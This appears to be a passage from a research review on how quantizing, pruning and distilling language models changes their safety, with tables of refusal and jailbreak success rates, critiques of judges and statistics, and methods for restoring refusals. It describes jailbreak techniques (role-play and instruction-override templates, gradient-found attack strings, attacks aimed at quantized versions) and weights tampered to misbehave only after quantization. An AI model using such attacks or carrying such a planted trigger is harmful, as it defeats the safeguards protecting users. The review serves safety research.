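*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on two models, using 1,067 questions that a cautious model would probably decline. Gemma 2 27B judged the replies and agreed with human raters 92% of the time. One method, QUIK, leaves the most sensitive parts of each layer unrounded. Two others, QuIP# and AQLM, round weights in groups instead of one by one, which wastes less precision when there are very few bits. The table shows the share of safe replies.

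| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. With about a thousand questions, a loss of 8 points is too large to be chance, so a method's safety on one model is a poor guide to its safety on another. Using fewer bits didn't always make a model less safe. Llama was about as safe with AQLM at 2 bits as with AWQ at 4, and QuIP# did no more damage at 2 bits than at 4.

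Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also found changes in both directions. They tested five methods on three models. They measured attack success with HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, varying the generation settings and using a classifier to judge the replies. They measured how often replies were safe with MultiJail, which has the same harmful requests in several languages, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

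| Model | Version | Attack success | Safe replies, English | Safe replies, Korean | Safe replies, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Full precision | 9.3% | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 8.7% | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 8.7% | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full precision | 9.7% | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 11.0% | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
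| | AWQ, 4 bits | 9.0% | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full precision | 12.7% | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | GPTQ, 4 bits | 15.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| | AWQ, 4 bits | 14.0% | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |

Attack success rose in three of the six 4-bit versions and fell in the other three, never by more than 2.4 points. With FP8 and LLM.int8(), two 8-bit methods that choose the rounding scale while the model runs, attack success stayed within 1 point of the original rate for all three models.

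In Korean and Arabic, however, all 12 changes were for the worse. Averaged over the six versions, the share of safe replies fell by 0.9 points in English, 5.7 in Korean and 6.5 in Arabic. This is the most consistent sign of harm from 4-bit rounding in any of these studies. It fits the weak-training argument if safety training covered these languages less thoroughly and left thinner margins in them. But some of the replies not counted as safe may have been invalid rather than harmful, since the judge could use either label and a quantized model may write worse Korean. Another possible cause is that GPTQ and AWQ normally use English calibration text, which is a poor guide to the weights that matter for other languages.

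The largest comparison, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), found that quantization did little to make chat models easier to jailbreak. Prasad and Pal tested nine models at full precision, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 responses. At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, as the weak-training argument predicts.

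Prasad and Pal repeated every test at six sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and higher temperatures make the choice more random. At 1.0, their measure of how often a model's decisions flip reached 53.0% in the most vulnerable case, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

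Overall refusal rates vary less between runs than decisions on single prompts do. Xu and colleagues reran four of their quantized-cache tests at a temperature of 0.6, and the share of lost refusals changed by less than 5 points. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, gave similar overall results in three repeated runs across 26 open models. Random sampling therefore can't explain losses of 15 points or more, but it could account for many of the smaller changes at 4 bits.

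### When nonsense counts as compliance

Al Hakim and colleagues also tried SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. After this compression, Gemma-7B produced invalid or irrelevant text, and its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 66.6% to 35.8%. The classifier counted every broken reply as a successful attack, which raised the measured attack success rate from 9.3% to 100%, so the researchers left this combination out of their analysis.

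Partial damage is harder to spot. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, put 450 unsafe requests from *SORRY-Bench* to Qwen3-1.7B. After plain 4-bit rounding, compliance rose by 20.89 points, from 56.67% to 77.56%. They also checked the replies for repetition by counting sequences of three words:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{unique}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

For example, a reply with 100 such sequences, of which 60 are distinct, has an R of 0.4. Agnihotri and colleagues called a reply incoherent if R was above 0.3. The share of incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%. One reply to a request for an insult repeated the word "insinuating" over and over.

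If 42% of the replies were incoherent, at most 58% can have been both coherent and compliant, even if every coherent reply complied. The original model complied with 56.67% of the requests, so the share of usable harmful answers can have risen only slightly and may well have fallen. The compressed model also solved only 9% of a set of programming problems, down from 41%, so compression had damaged abilities unrelated to refusal.

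Human raters can distinguish unsafe replies from nonsense. Kharinaev and colleagues asked five linguists to label replies as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or erroneous, where erroneous meant gibberish or repetition. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits with QuIP# reduced safe replies from 90.6% to 78.8%, while unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5% and erroneous ones from 0.7% to 6.3%. Severe quantization therefore made this model less safe, but the increase in unsafe replies accounts for only about half of the fall in safe ones, and errors account for most of the rest.

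Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of gibberish replies, because the model only has to rank given answers. But they measure whether a model picks the right answers to safety questions, which can change independently of whether it refuses harmful requests. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other researchers had removed the direction responsible for refusal. The human raters found 37% of its replies unsafe, yet it scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original. Al Hakim and colleagues found the reverse when they quantized another copy of Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ. Its score on the same test fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, while attack success rose by only 1.3 points.

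Small samples can mislead even when the replies are coherent. Agnihotri and colleagues put 300 *SORRY-Bench* requests to the larger Qwen3-4B, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. Compliance rose from 14.67% (44 requests) to 19.00% (57) with plain 4-bit rounding but fell to 11.00% (33) under AWQ. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 3 points if the samples are treated as independent, so neither change is clearly different from zero. The researchers ran each test only once.

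The change was larger on DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with requests to deceive. After plain 4-bit quantization, Qwen3-4B complied 53.67% of the time, up from 42.67%. It followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original (82.3% against 83.3%), but its success on ordinary requests from real users fell from 66.0% to 57.7%. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that quantization does the most harm on vague or borderline requests. If so, some of the lost caution would be part of a wider loss of judgement.

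Refusal-phrase checks are another source of error. In Kadadekar's study, such a check and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B. Two judge models agreed much more closely, with Claude Sonnet 4 matching Gemma 3's labels on 89.9% of 11,470 responses. All ten versions that Kadadekar had flagged as dangerous remained flagged after the relabelling.

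### Fine-tuning data as a hidden cause

Some quantization methods also train the model, and the training data alone can weaken refusals. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with three methods. AQLM here includes some fine-tuning. LLM-QAT, a form of quantization-aware training, adjusts all the weights with the rounding in place, while QLoRA trains a small add-on to the rounded model. Each method used either ten ordinary conversations or ten harmful requests with harmful answers as training data. The table shows attack success on AdvBench for the Llama model, which gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time before quantization. AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it has no results for harmful data.

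| Method | Ordinary data, 8 bits | Ordinary data, 4 bits | Ordinary data, 3 bits | Ordinary data, 2 bits | Harmful data, 8 bits | Harmful data, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 28.6% | 40.1% | 75.3% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% | 65.4% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| AWQ (no fine-tuning) | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% | – | – |

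For the three methods that include fine-tuning, going from 8 to 4 bits on ordinary data added less than 2 points. At 4 bits, replacing the ordinary data with harmful data added 43 to 59 points, so the data mattered far more than the rounding between 8 and 4 bits. Going from 4 to 2 bits on ordinary data added 20 to 40 points. Because the data stayed the same, this increase is much better evidence of harm from rounding.

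Fine-tuning probably also caused most of the jump from 0.3% to at least 15% at 8 bits. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that even slight fine-tuning can weaken safety in full-precision models. They also tested the fine-tuned models with an instruction to always execute the user's requests, which could have raised the rates further. Testing a full-precision model fine-tuned on the same ten conversations, with the same instruction, would show how much of the jump the rounding caused. Results from a third dataset, made to train obedience, are even harder to interpret because those models were tested with a demand for absolute obedience.

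In Chen and colleagues' tests, 4-bit AWQ raised the attack success rate on Llama by about 12 points. Averaged over six sampling settings, the rate was 24.6% at full precision, 34.6% at 8 bits and 36.4% at 4 bits. Their main comparison shows a much larger gap, with 42.4% for the 4-bit model and 0.3% for the original. But the 42.4% is the highest rate from the test that varied the sampling settings, and the full-precision model already reached 18% to 30% in that test.

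Quantizing to 8 bits did nearly as much harm as quantizing to 4, which is odd because the rounding levels are about 16 times closer together at 8 bits, so the errors should be far smaller. Kadadekar, Kaya, and Al Hakim and colleagues all found little change at 8 bits with methods other than AWQ. Something other than the size of the rounding error may have made these AWQ versions less safe.

Data could also matter for methods that only use calibration text, such as GPTQ, if the text contains no refusals. Engineers could then, in principle, avoid the harm by choosing different text, without using more bits. They could test this by quantizing the same model several times with the same method and number of bits, changing only the calibration text.

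### Attacks aimed at the quantized version

A quantized model that refuses plain requests as well as the original might still have weaknesses that the original lacks. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a string of text that, when added to an unsafe request, would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply while the original refused. They tested the string on 426 requests not used in the search. The table shows compliance as judged by a language model trained for *SORRY-Bench* and by a method that only looked for refusal phrases.

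| Judge | Original, no string | 4-bit, no string | Original, with string | 4-bit, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 35.9% | 44.1% | 32.6% | 46.2% |
| Refusal phrases | 38.3% | 46.2% | 44.6% | 80.1% |

According to the trained judge, the string widened the gap between the versions from 8.2 to 13.6 points. Most of that increase came from the original refusing more often. The 4-bit version's compliance rose by only 2.1 points, or about 9 of the 426 requests. By the phrase check, the gap was 35.5 points, because the string often made the 4-bit version open with "Sure" without giving much harmful content.

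The two versions reacted differently to the same text, so a safety test on the original doesn't fully cover the quantized model. But Agnihotri and colleagues didn't look for strings that work only on the original, so their result shows that the versions have different weaknesses without showing that the 4-bit version has more.

Other jailbreak results also depend on whether the attacker designed the attack on the original or the compressed model. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantization with methods such as GPTQ and AWQ can make models more resistant to transferred attacks but more vulnerable to direct ones. Compressed caches also blocked many attacks that researchers had designed on the uncompressed model. An attacker who can run the quantized model doesn't need transferred attacks, so tests that use only transferred attacks may make quantization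 look protective.

Someone with access to the weights can also tamper with a model so that it behaves well until a user quantizes it. Rounding the weights then activates behaviour that was planted deliberately, whereas a model nobody tampered with may become easier to jailbreak as an unintended side effect of rounding.

### Restoring refusals at low precision

If rounding only disturbs refusal, developers should be able to restore it without giving back any bits. Chen and colleagues' repair method, Q-resafe, comes close to a direct test of this. They give each prompt to both the full-precision model and the quantized one, and treat the full-precision answer $y_w$ as better than the quantized answer $y_l$. Training then lowers the loss

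$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model being repaired gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability before the repair, β sets the strength of the preference and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the other one less likely.

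To limit side effects, Q-resafe changes only the weights that matter most for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's absolute value by that of its loss gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.10, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.02. The repaired weights stay in the same low-precision format.

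On the 4-bit Llama-2 model, changing the top 60% of weights cut attack success from 42.2% to 1.8%, close to the original 0.3%, and raised the score on a general conversation test from 6.4 to 7.1 out of 10. For this model at least, 4 bits per weight were enough to encode nearly all of the lost refusal behavior. After the repair, attack success was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. Too little capacity could explain this pattern, but so could too little training, since the 2-bit model had more damage to repair.

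Changing only selected weights mainly saved time. Changing all of them lowered attack success only from 1.8% to 1.6%, while computing time rose from 1.2 to 2.1 hours. Changing 40% left attack success at 5.5%, and changing 20% left it at 13.9%. On a QLoRA model, ordinary preference training reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe but took about three times as long, while training on example answers alone left attack success at 26.9%. Most of the recovery therefore came from the preference training. Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* takes another approach, projecting the quantized weights back into directions associated with safety.

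Other repairs require no training and instead leave selected weights unrounded. Chen and colleagues did this with AWQ on Llama-2. Average attack success across the six sampling settings fell from 36.4% to 25.0%, close to the 24.6% at full precision. On Gemma, it fell from 15.9% to 10.3%, compared with 9.7% at full precision.

Al Hakim and colleagues choose which weights to protect partly by a safety score, which is a weight's average squared gradient on harmful prompts minus its average squared gradient on ordinary ones. A weight that matters equally for both scores zero. They add a similar score for fairness, then keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4. The model averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than an 8-bit model uses, and the 8-bit FP8 and LLM.int8() versions had already shown little loss of safety on English prompts.

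Some of the gains are also too large to be only a recovery of safety lost to quantization. With protected weights, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 66.1% of the Korean requests, compared with 9.6% under ordinary AWQ and 15.2% at full precision. Leaving a weight unrounded can undo the effect of rounding it, but it can't make the model refuse requests that the original answered. Either the remaining rounding must have pushed the model toward refusal in Korean, or the judge must have counted replies that weren't refusals as safe. Tests on harmless Korean requests would show whether the model had become more likely to refuse everything.

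Protecting fewer weights may be enough. With 20% of Llama's weights at 16 bits, or 6.4 bits per weight on average, attack success on HEx-PHI was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% when 60% were protected. Accuracy on the multiple-choice safety test fell from 75.7% to 73.8%. But attack success on HEx-PHI was already 9.0% with ordinary AWQ, slightly below the full-precision model's 9.7%, so there was no loss of safety on these English prompts for the protection to reverse. A better test would use a quantized model that stopped refusing many harmful requests but stayed coherent, such as Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B.

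## Whether pruning makes chat models easier to jailbreak

Pruning has made chat models harder to jailbreak in some tests and easier in others. Some models resisted jailbreaks better after 10% to 30% of their weights were removed, while others complied with more than twice as many harmful requests after losing half their weights. The amount of pruning explains part of the difference, but the pattern of removed weights, the method used to choose them, the model and the type of prompt also matter.

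### Light pruning and disguised requests

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each one into ten jailbreak templates, such as a role-play or an order to ignore earlier instructions. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on the resulting 2,250 prompts, before and after using Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights. With 20% removed, Llama-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. Vicuna 1.3 gained less, and Mistral v0.2 hardly changed. With 30% removed, Llama-2 Chat did worse than the unpruned model.

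The pruning percentages for these models apply only to the attention layers. Those layers hold about a third of Llama-2-7B's weights, so removing 20% of their weights removes 6% or 7% of the whole model. Pruning all the layers, or only the non-attention ones, gave less protection than pruning only the attention layers.

The pruned models' greater resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't due to a loss of general ability. Hasan and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was wrong or irrelevant, so a model too damaged to follow the jailbreak would have been scored as less safe. Pruning also lowered Llama-2 Chat's score on a broad knowledge test only slightly, from 48.3% to 47.5%.

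The researchers suggest that light pruning makes the model less distracted by the jailbreak template. They measured how much of the attention from the words of the harmful request went to other words in the same request. This share peaked at 20% pruning, as did refusals. Pruning also made the templates less predictable to the model, relative to the harmful tasks alone. Less distraction would help only a model that tends to refuse harmful requests, which could explain why Mistral, the least safe of the three models before pruning, did not improve. But it is weak evidence that reduced distraction caused the extra refusals, because the two measures were shown to peak together in only one model, at one of four pruning levels.

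The study's other tests provide little further evidence. When Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench into the same templates, Llama-2 Chat refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts before pruning and 5,706 at 20% pruning. They also attacked it on ten requests with strings found by gradient search. The attack worked on 4 requests before pruning, and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% pruning. They report the result at 30% as significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but an exact test gives about 0.09, and comparing four pruned models with the original raises the chance of a false positive.

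*Compressed but Compromised?*, a 2025 workshop paper, also reports that pruning of 10% to 30% made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them more vulnerable.

Light pruning had no clear effect on newer models. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) includes baseline measurements on five ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing 20% of the weights changed the attack success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points with any of three pruning methods. The rates move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests 300 prompts, so changes this small could easily be chance. The prompts that the paper prints as examples of jailbreaks are plain harmful requests. If pruning protects a model by making disguised requests easier to recognize, it can't help against prompts like these.

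### Removing half the weights

Removing half the weights from the same five models made them less safe, except under magnitude pruning. SparseGPT, one of the methods in the table, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, common sense, programming and arithmetic. The last two rows are averages over the five models.

| Attack success | Unpruned | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | Wanda, 2:4 |
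|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 5.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% | 4.7% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 62.3% | 70.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 17.0% | 21.7% |
| Average attack success | 12.3% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 25.1% | 31.2% |
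| Average ability | 66.1% | 37.4% | 52.7% | 52.6% | 36.8% | 35.1% |

The pattern of zeros made a large difference. Scattered 50% pruning and 2:4 pruning both delete half the weights, but with Wanda, average attack success was 19.4% for the first and 31.2% for the second. The number of remaining parameters can't explain this gap. (The 2:4 rule allows only six arrangements of zeros in each group of four weights. By Kumar and colleagues' count, which includes the information stored in the pattern, it therefore leaves somewhat less capacity.)

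Unfortunately, 2:4 is the pattern engineers have the most reason to use. On Llama-3.1-8B, von Rad and colleagues measured about 41,500 tokens per second before pruning, 42,300 with scattered pruning and 71,200 with the 2:4 pattern. Scattered pruning didn't reduce memory use either. The light, scattered pruning that seemed to protect Llama-2 Chat therefore has little practical value as compression.

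Loss of ability alone doesn't determine the attack success rate. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average ability after 50% magnitude pruning (22.5%) as after 2:4 pruning with Wanda (22.1%), but attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after magnitude pruning and 29.3% after Wanda. Magnitude pruning damaged the model's ordinary language more. It picked the right ending for a short passage 36% of the time, compared with 48% after Wanda and 25% by guessing. The Wanda version may have scored higher on attack success just because it wrote well enough for a judge to count its replies as harmful. It solved only 1.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems, so its instructions for anything complicated probably wouldn't work.

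Mistral-7B fits this explanation less well. After magnitude pruning it still chose the right ending 77% of the time, down from 83%, but attack success fell by 10 points. It also refused few harmless requests. The baseline measurements don't show why it became safer.

The choice of model affected attack success as much as the pruning method did. Gemma-2-9B's attack success rate stayed at or below 6% throughout, while Mistral-7B's was 43.7% before any pruning. Attack success also rose less in larger Qwen2.5 models. Under 2:4 pruning with Wanda, it rose from 7.7% to 29.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model, from 3.0% to 13.3% in the 14-billion model and from 4.0% to 7.0% in the 32-billion model.

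It is hard to tell from these results whether pruning harms safety more than ability, because the answer depends on how safety is measured. Scattered 50% pruning with Wanda cut average ability by a fifth and raised the attack success rate by more than half. But the share of requests on which the attack failed fell by only 8%, from 87.7% to 80.6%, a smaller relative drop than the one in ability.

### A combined safety score

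Von Rad and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with seven compression methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (J), refusal of plain harmful requests, which they call misuse (M), and correct handling of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (X). Each is divided by the original model's result:

$$S = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{J}{J_0} + \frac{M}{M_0} + \frac{X}{X_0}\right)$$

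A score of 100 means the compressed model did as well as the original on average. The table leaves out X and the distilled models.

| Version | Llama, score | Llama, jailbreaks resisted | Llama, misuse refused | Qwen, score | Qwen, jailbreaks resisted | Qwen, misuse refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 87.0% | 87.0% | 100 | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 100.7 | 91.0% | 77.9% | 76.7 | 35.0% | 85.9% |
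| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.7 | 91.0% | 59.5% | 89.3 | 81.9% | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 100.9 | 87.1% | 80.1% | 78.3 | 35.0% | 81.9% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.1 | 91.0% | 68.3% | 92.3 | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98.0 | 77.9% | 87.1% | 93.1 | 77.9% | 89.4% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84.4 | 37.0% | 88.7% | 86.8 | 59.5% | 87.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 101.9 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 96.3 | 79.5% | 89.6% |

After unstructured 50% pruning with Wanda, Qwen's safety score fell by almost a quarter, while Llama's did not fall. Llama did refuse fewer plain harmful requests, but gains on the other two parts of the score offset that loss. This is likely whenever a model refuses less in general, because it then does better on harmless requests that sound dangerous. With 2:4 pruning, Llama's misuse refusals fell by 27 points, but its results on those harmless requests rose from 57% to 65%, and its overall score fell only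 to 95.7.

Across 17 pairs of model and method, including the distilled models, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the safety score and retained performance. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. At face value, this result contradicts the idea that compressed models become less safe simply because they become less capable.

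Measuring retained performance as the average of the four performance scores reproduces the overall correlation of −0.04. The same average has a correlation of 0.83 with misuse refusal and about −0.56 with jailbreak resistance. In these data, the models that kept more ability also kept more of their plain refusals, and the overall correlation is near zero because the parts of the score moved in opposite directions. All these correlations are less certain than the 17 pairs suggest, because the pairs come from only two original models.

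The jailbreak figures are doubtful. In the detailed results, 13 of the 19 also appear among the misuse figures, to two decimal places and mostly for a different model or method. So many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so there is probably a copying error. Three different compressed versions of Qwen also have a jailbreak resistance of exactly 35.00%. The scoring is a separate problem, because the automated judge agreed with a human on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak replies that the researchers checked. Qwen's apparent collapse at 50% is therefore weak evidence, especially since Qwen recovers under 2:4 pruning, which did more harm to Qwen2.5-7B in the baseline measurements above.

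### Plain requests, attack strings and calibration text

A better test of whether pruning helps attackers is to give the same model harmful requests with and without an attack. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with 100 AdvBench requests and a few attack strings they had found in advance. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, calibrating it either on ordinary instructions without safety-related prompts or on harmful requests followed by refusals.

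The refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between this direction in the pruned model and in the original.

| Model | Version | Success, plain requests | Success, with attack string | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 16% | 9% | – |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 0.54 |
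| | Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 0.35 |
| | Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1% | 1% | – |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | 0.90 |
| | Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 0.73 |

With ordinary calibration text, pruning hardly changed how often the models complied with plain requests, but attack strings worked on 15 and 12 more requests out of 100. This follows from the weak-training argument if models under attack only narrowly refuse. It is also the clearest sign here that pruning can weaken resistance to attack more than it weakens refusal of plain requests. But Chhabra and Khalili only looked for refusal phrases, so some of the extra successes could be nonsense replies triggered by the strings. The same problem could account for part of the 60% under magnitude pruning.

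Calibrating on refusals removed most of the damage in both models, with the same pruning method and number of deleted weights. This is probably because weights that matter only for refusing score low on calibration text without refusals, so pruning deletes them. The refusals used for calibration answered other requests from the same collection as the test, so the benefit may be smaller for unfamiliar requests.

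Other skills depend on the calibration text too. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on reasoning problems instead of web text, the pruned Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.0% of a set of arithmetic problems, up from 36.9%. The same change did not significantly improve reasoning in quantized models.

Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruning makes models less safe by shifting the refusal direction. In every compressed model they tested, a single direction still controlled refusal. Removing it made the model comply, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Under 8-bit quantization and 4-bit AWQ, the direction's similarity to the original was at least 0.99. However, a larger shift did not always make a model less safe. In both Llama models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions did, yet the models calibrated on refusals resisted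 attack strings better.

Part of the apparent shift also comes from the measurement. The researchers choose the layer and prompt position where the direction works best, and that location changed in most of the pruned models. It stayed the same only in Llama-3-8B calibrated on ordinary instructions, where the similarity was 0.90. Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in quantized models that had largely stopped refusing, so a stable direction does not guarantee safety.

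Still, the original direction is useful for repair. Chhabra and Khalili slightly strengthened one layer's output along it. In the pruned Llama-2-7B calibrated on ordinary instructions, this cut the success rate of attack strings from 24% to about 14%. Accuracy on general tests changed by at most 2 points in the models they repaired. The pruned model evidently still had the capacity to refuse more often than it did.

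### When text prediction looks unharmed

Engineers often check a pruned model by its perplexity on ordinary text. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found that this check can miss large changes in behaviour. They asked three chat models questions about people from different age, religious and other groups, but gave too little information to answer them, so the right answer was always that nobody could tell.

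Pruning half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised perplexity by only 3.5%, but it raised the share of answers that relied on a stereotype from 28.2% to 51.9%. Random guessing among the three options would give 33%, so confusion alone doesn't explain the increase. Perplexity rose more in Gemma-2-9B (46.5%) and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini (27.6%), but their reliance on stereotypes hardly changed. At 70% pruning, all three models gave stereotyped answers 33% to 41% of the time, close enough to guessing that lost ability could explain much of the result.

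Rath and Maliakkal suggest that when Wanda is calibrated on web text, it keeps the weights needed for fluent writing and discards those that help a model withhold judgement. They tested only one calibration text, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits how calibration affects refusals. Their results concern bias, and a model can become more biased without becoming easier to jailbreak.

### Choosing weights to make a model safer

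The effect of pruning can depend more on which weights are removed than on how many. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko point out that deleting a small number of neurons can substantially undermine refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make models safer by deleting the weights that contribute most to harmful replies.

They adapted Wanda's score by collecting harmful and harmless replies from the model itself and scoring every weight on each set, counting only the inputs that occur while the model writes its reply. They then divided each weight's harmful score by its harmless score. A weight that scores 6 on harmful replies and 2 on harmless ones has a ratio of 3, so it is a better candidate for deletion than a weight that scores 6 on both. The method deletes 10% of the weights in one part of the network, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until about 3%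 of the model's weights are gone.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B and for a Llama-3-8B model that later fine-tuning had made less safe. The last row gives a language model's rating of ordinary replies, out of 10.

| Measure | Mistral, original | Mistral, pruned | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to plain requests | 22.8% | 1.2% | 20.2% | 3.7% |
| Success of strings found by gradient search | 53.2% | 17.5% | 58.2% | 23.3% |
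| Success of prompts evolved by mutation | 45.7% | 0.7% | 65.5% | 10.2% |
| Success of prompts refined by another model | 54.0% | 21.8% | 68.2% | 43.0% |
| Success of prompts found by tree search | 51.2% | 13.5% | 45.0% | 29.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | 22.7% | 46.0% | 43.0% | 24.3% |
| Quality of ordinary replies | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

Mistral became safer partly because it refused more requests of every kind, and its refusals of harmless requests doubled. Llama-3's refusals of harmless requests fell by almost half, so greater caution can't explain its improvement. Both models also gave noticeably worse ordinary replies, even though pruning removed few weights.

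Choosing the weights step by step was essential. When Si and colleagues deleted 3% of Mistral's weights in a single pass, spread evenly over the network, unsafe replies fell only to 11.2% and the quality of ordinary replies dropped to 2.7. On an 8-bit version of Mistral, the step-by-step method cut unsafe replies from 20.7% to 3.8%, so pruning and quantization can work together.

Si and colleagues also found that the pruned Mistral predicted the text of harmful requests almost exactly as well as the original did, which suggests that it still understood them. But it gave a much lower probability to the first token of a harmful reply, and higher probabilities to common refusal phrases. Pruning therefore affected the start of the reply, where ordinary safety training has most of its effect.

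## Whether distillation passes on safety or weakens it

Researchers can compare a pruned or quantized model with the original. The effect of distillation on safety is harder to judge because several things change at once. The student usually has fewer parameters than the teacher, trains on new text, and copies a teacher that may be more or less safe than the student was before distillation.

To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to distill one teacher into students of several sizes, using the same text. To measure the effect of extra training, they would train a second copy of the student on that text without a teacher. To measure the teacher's influence, they would change the teacher and keep the student and prompts the same. The student's starting point also matters, because distillation can weaken refusals that a safety-trained chat model has already learned, but a plain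 text predictor has none at the start and can only gain them.

### Distilling on harmless instructions

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into safety-trained chat models with 2 or 3 billion from the same families. They trained the students on about 11,400 harmless instructions with answers. The loss gave equal weight to predicting the written answer and matching the teacher's probabilities.

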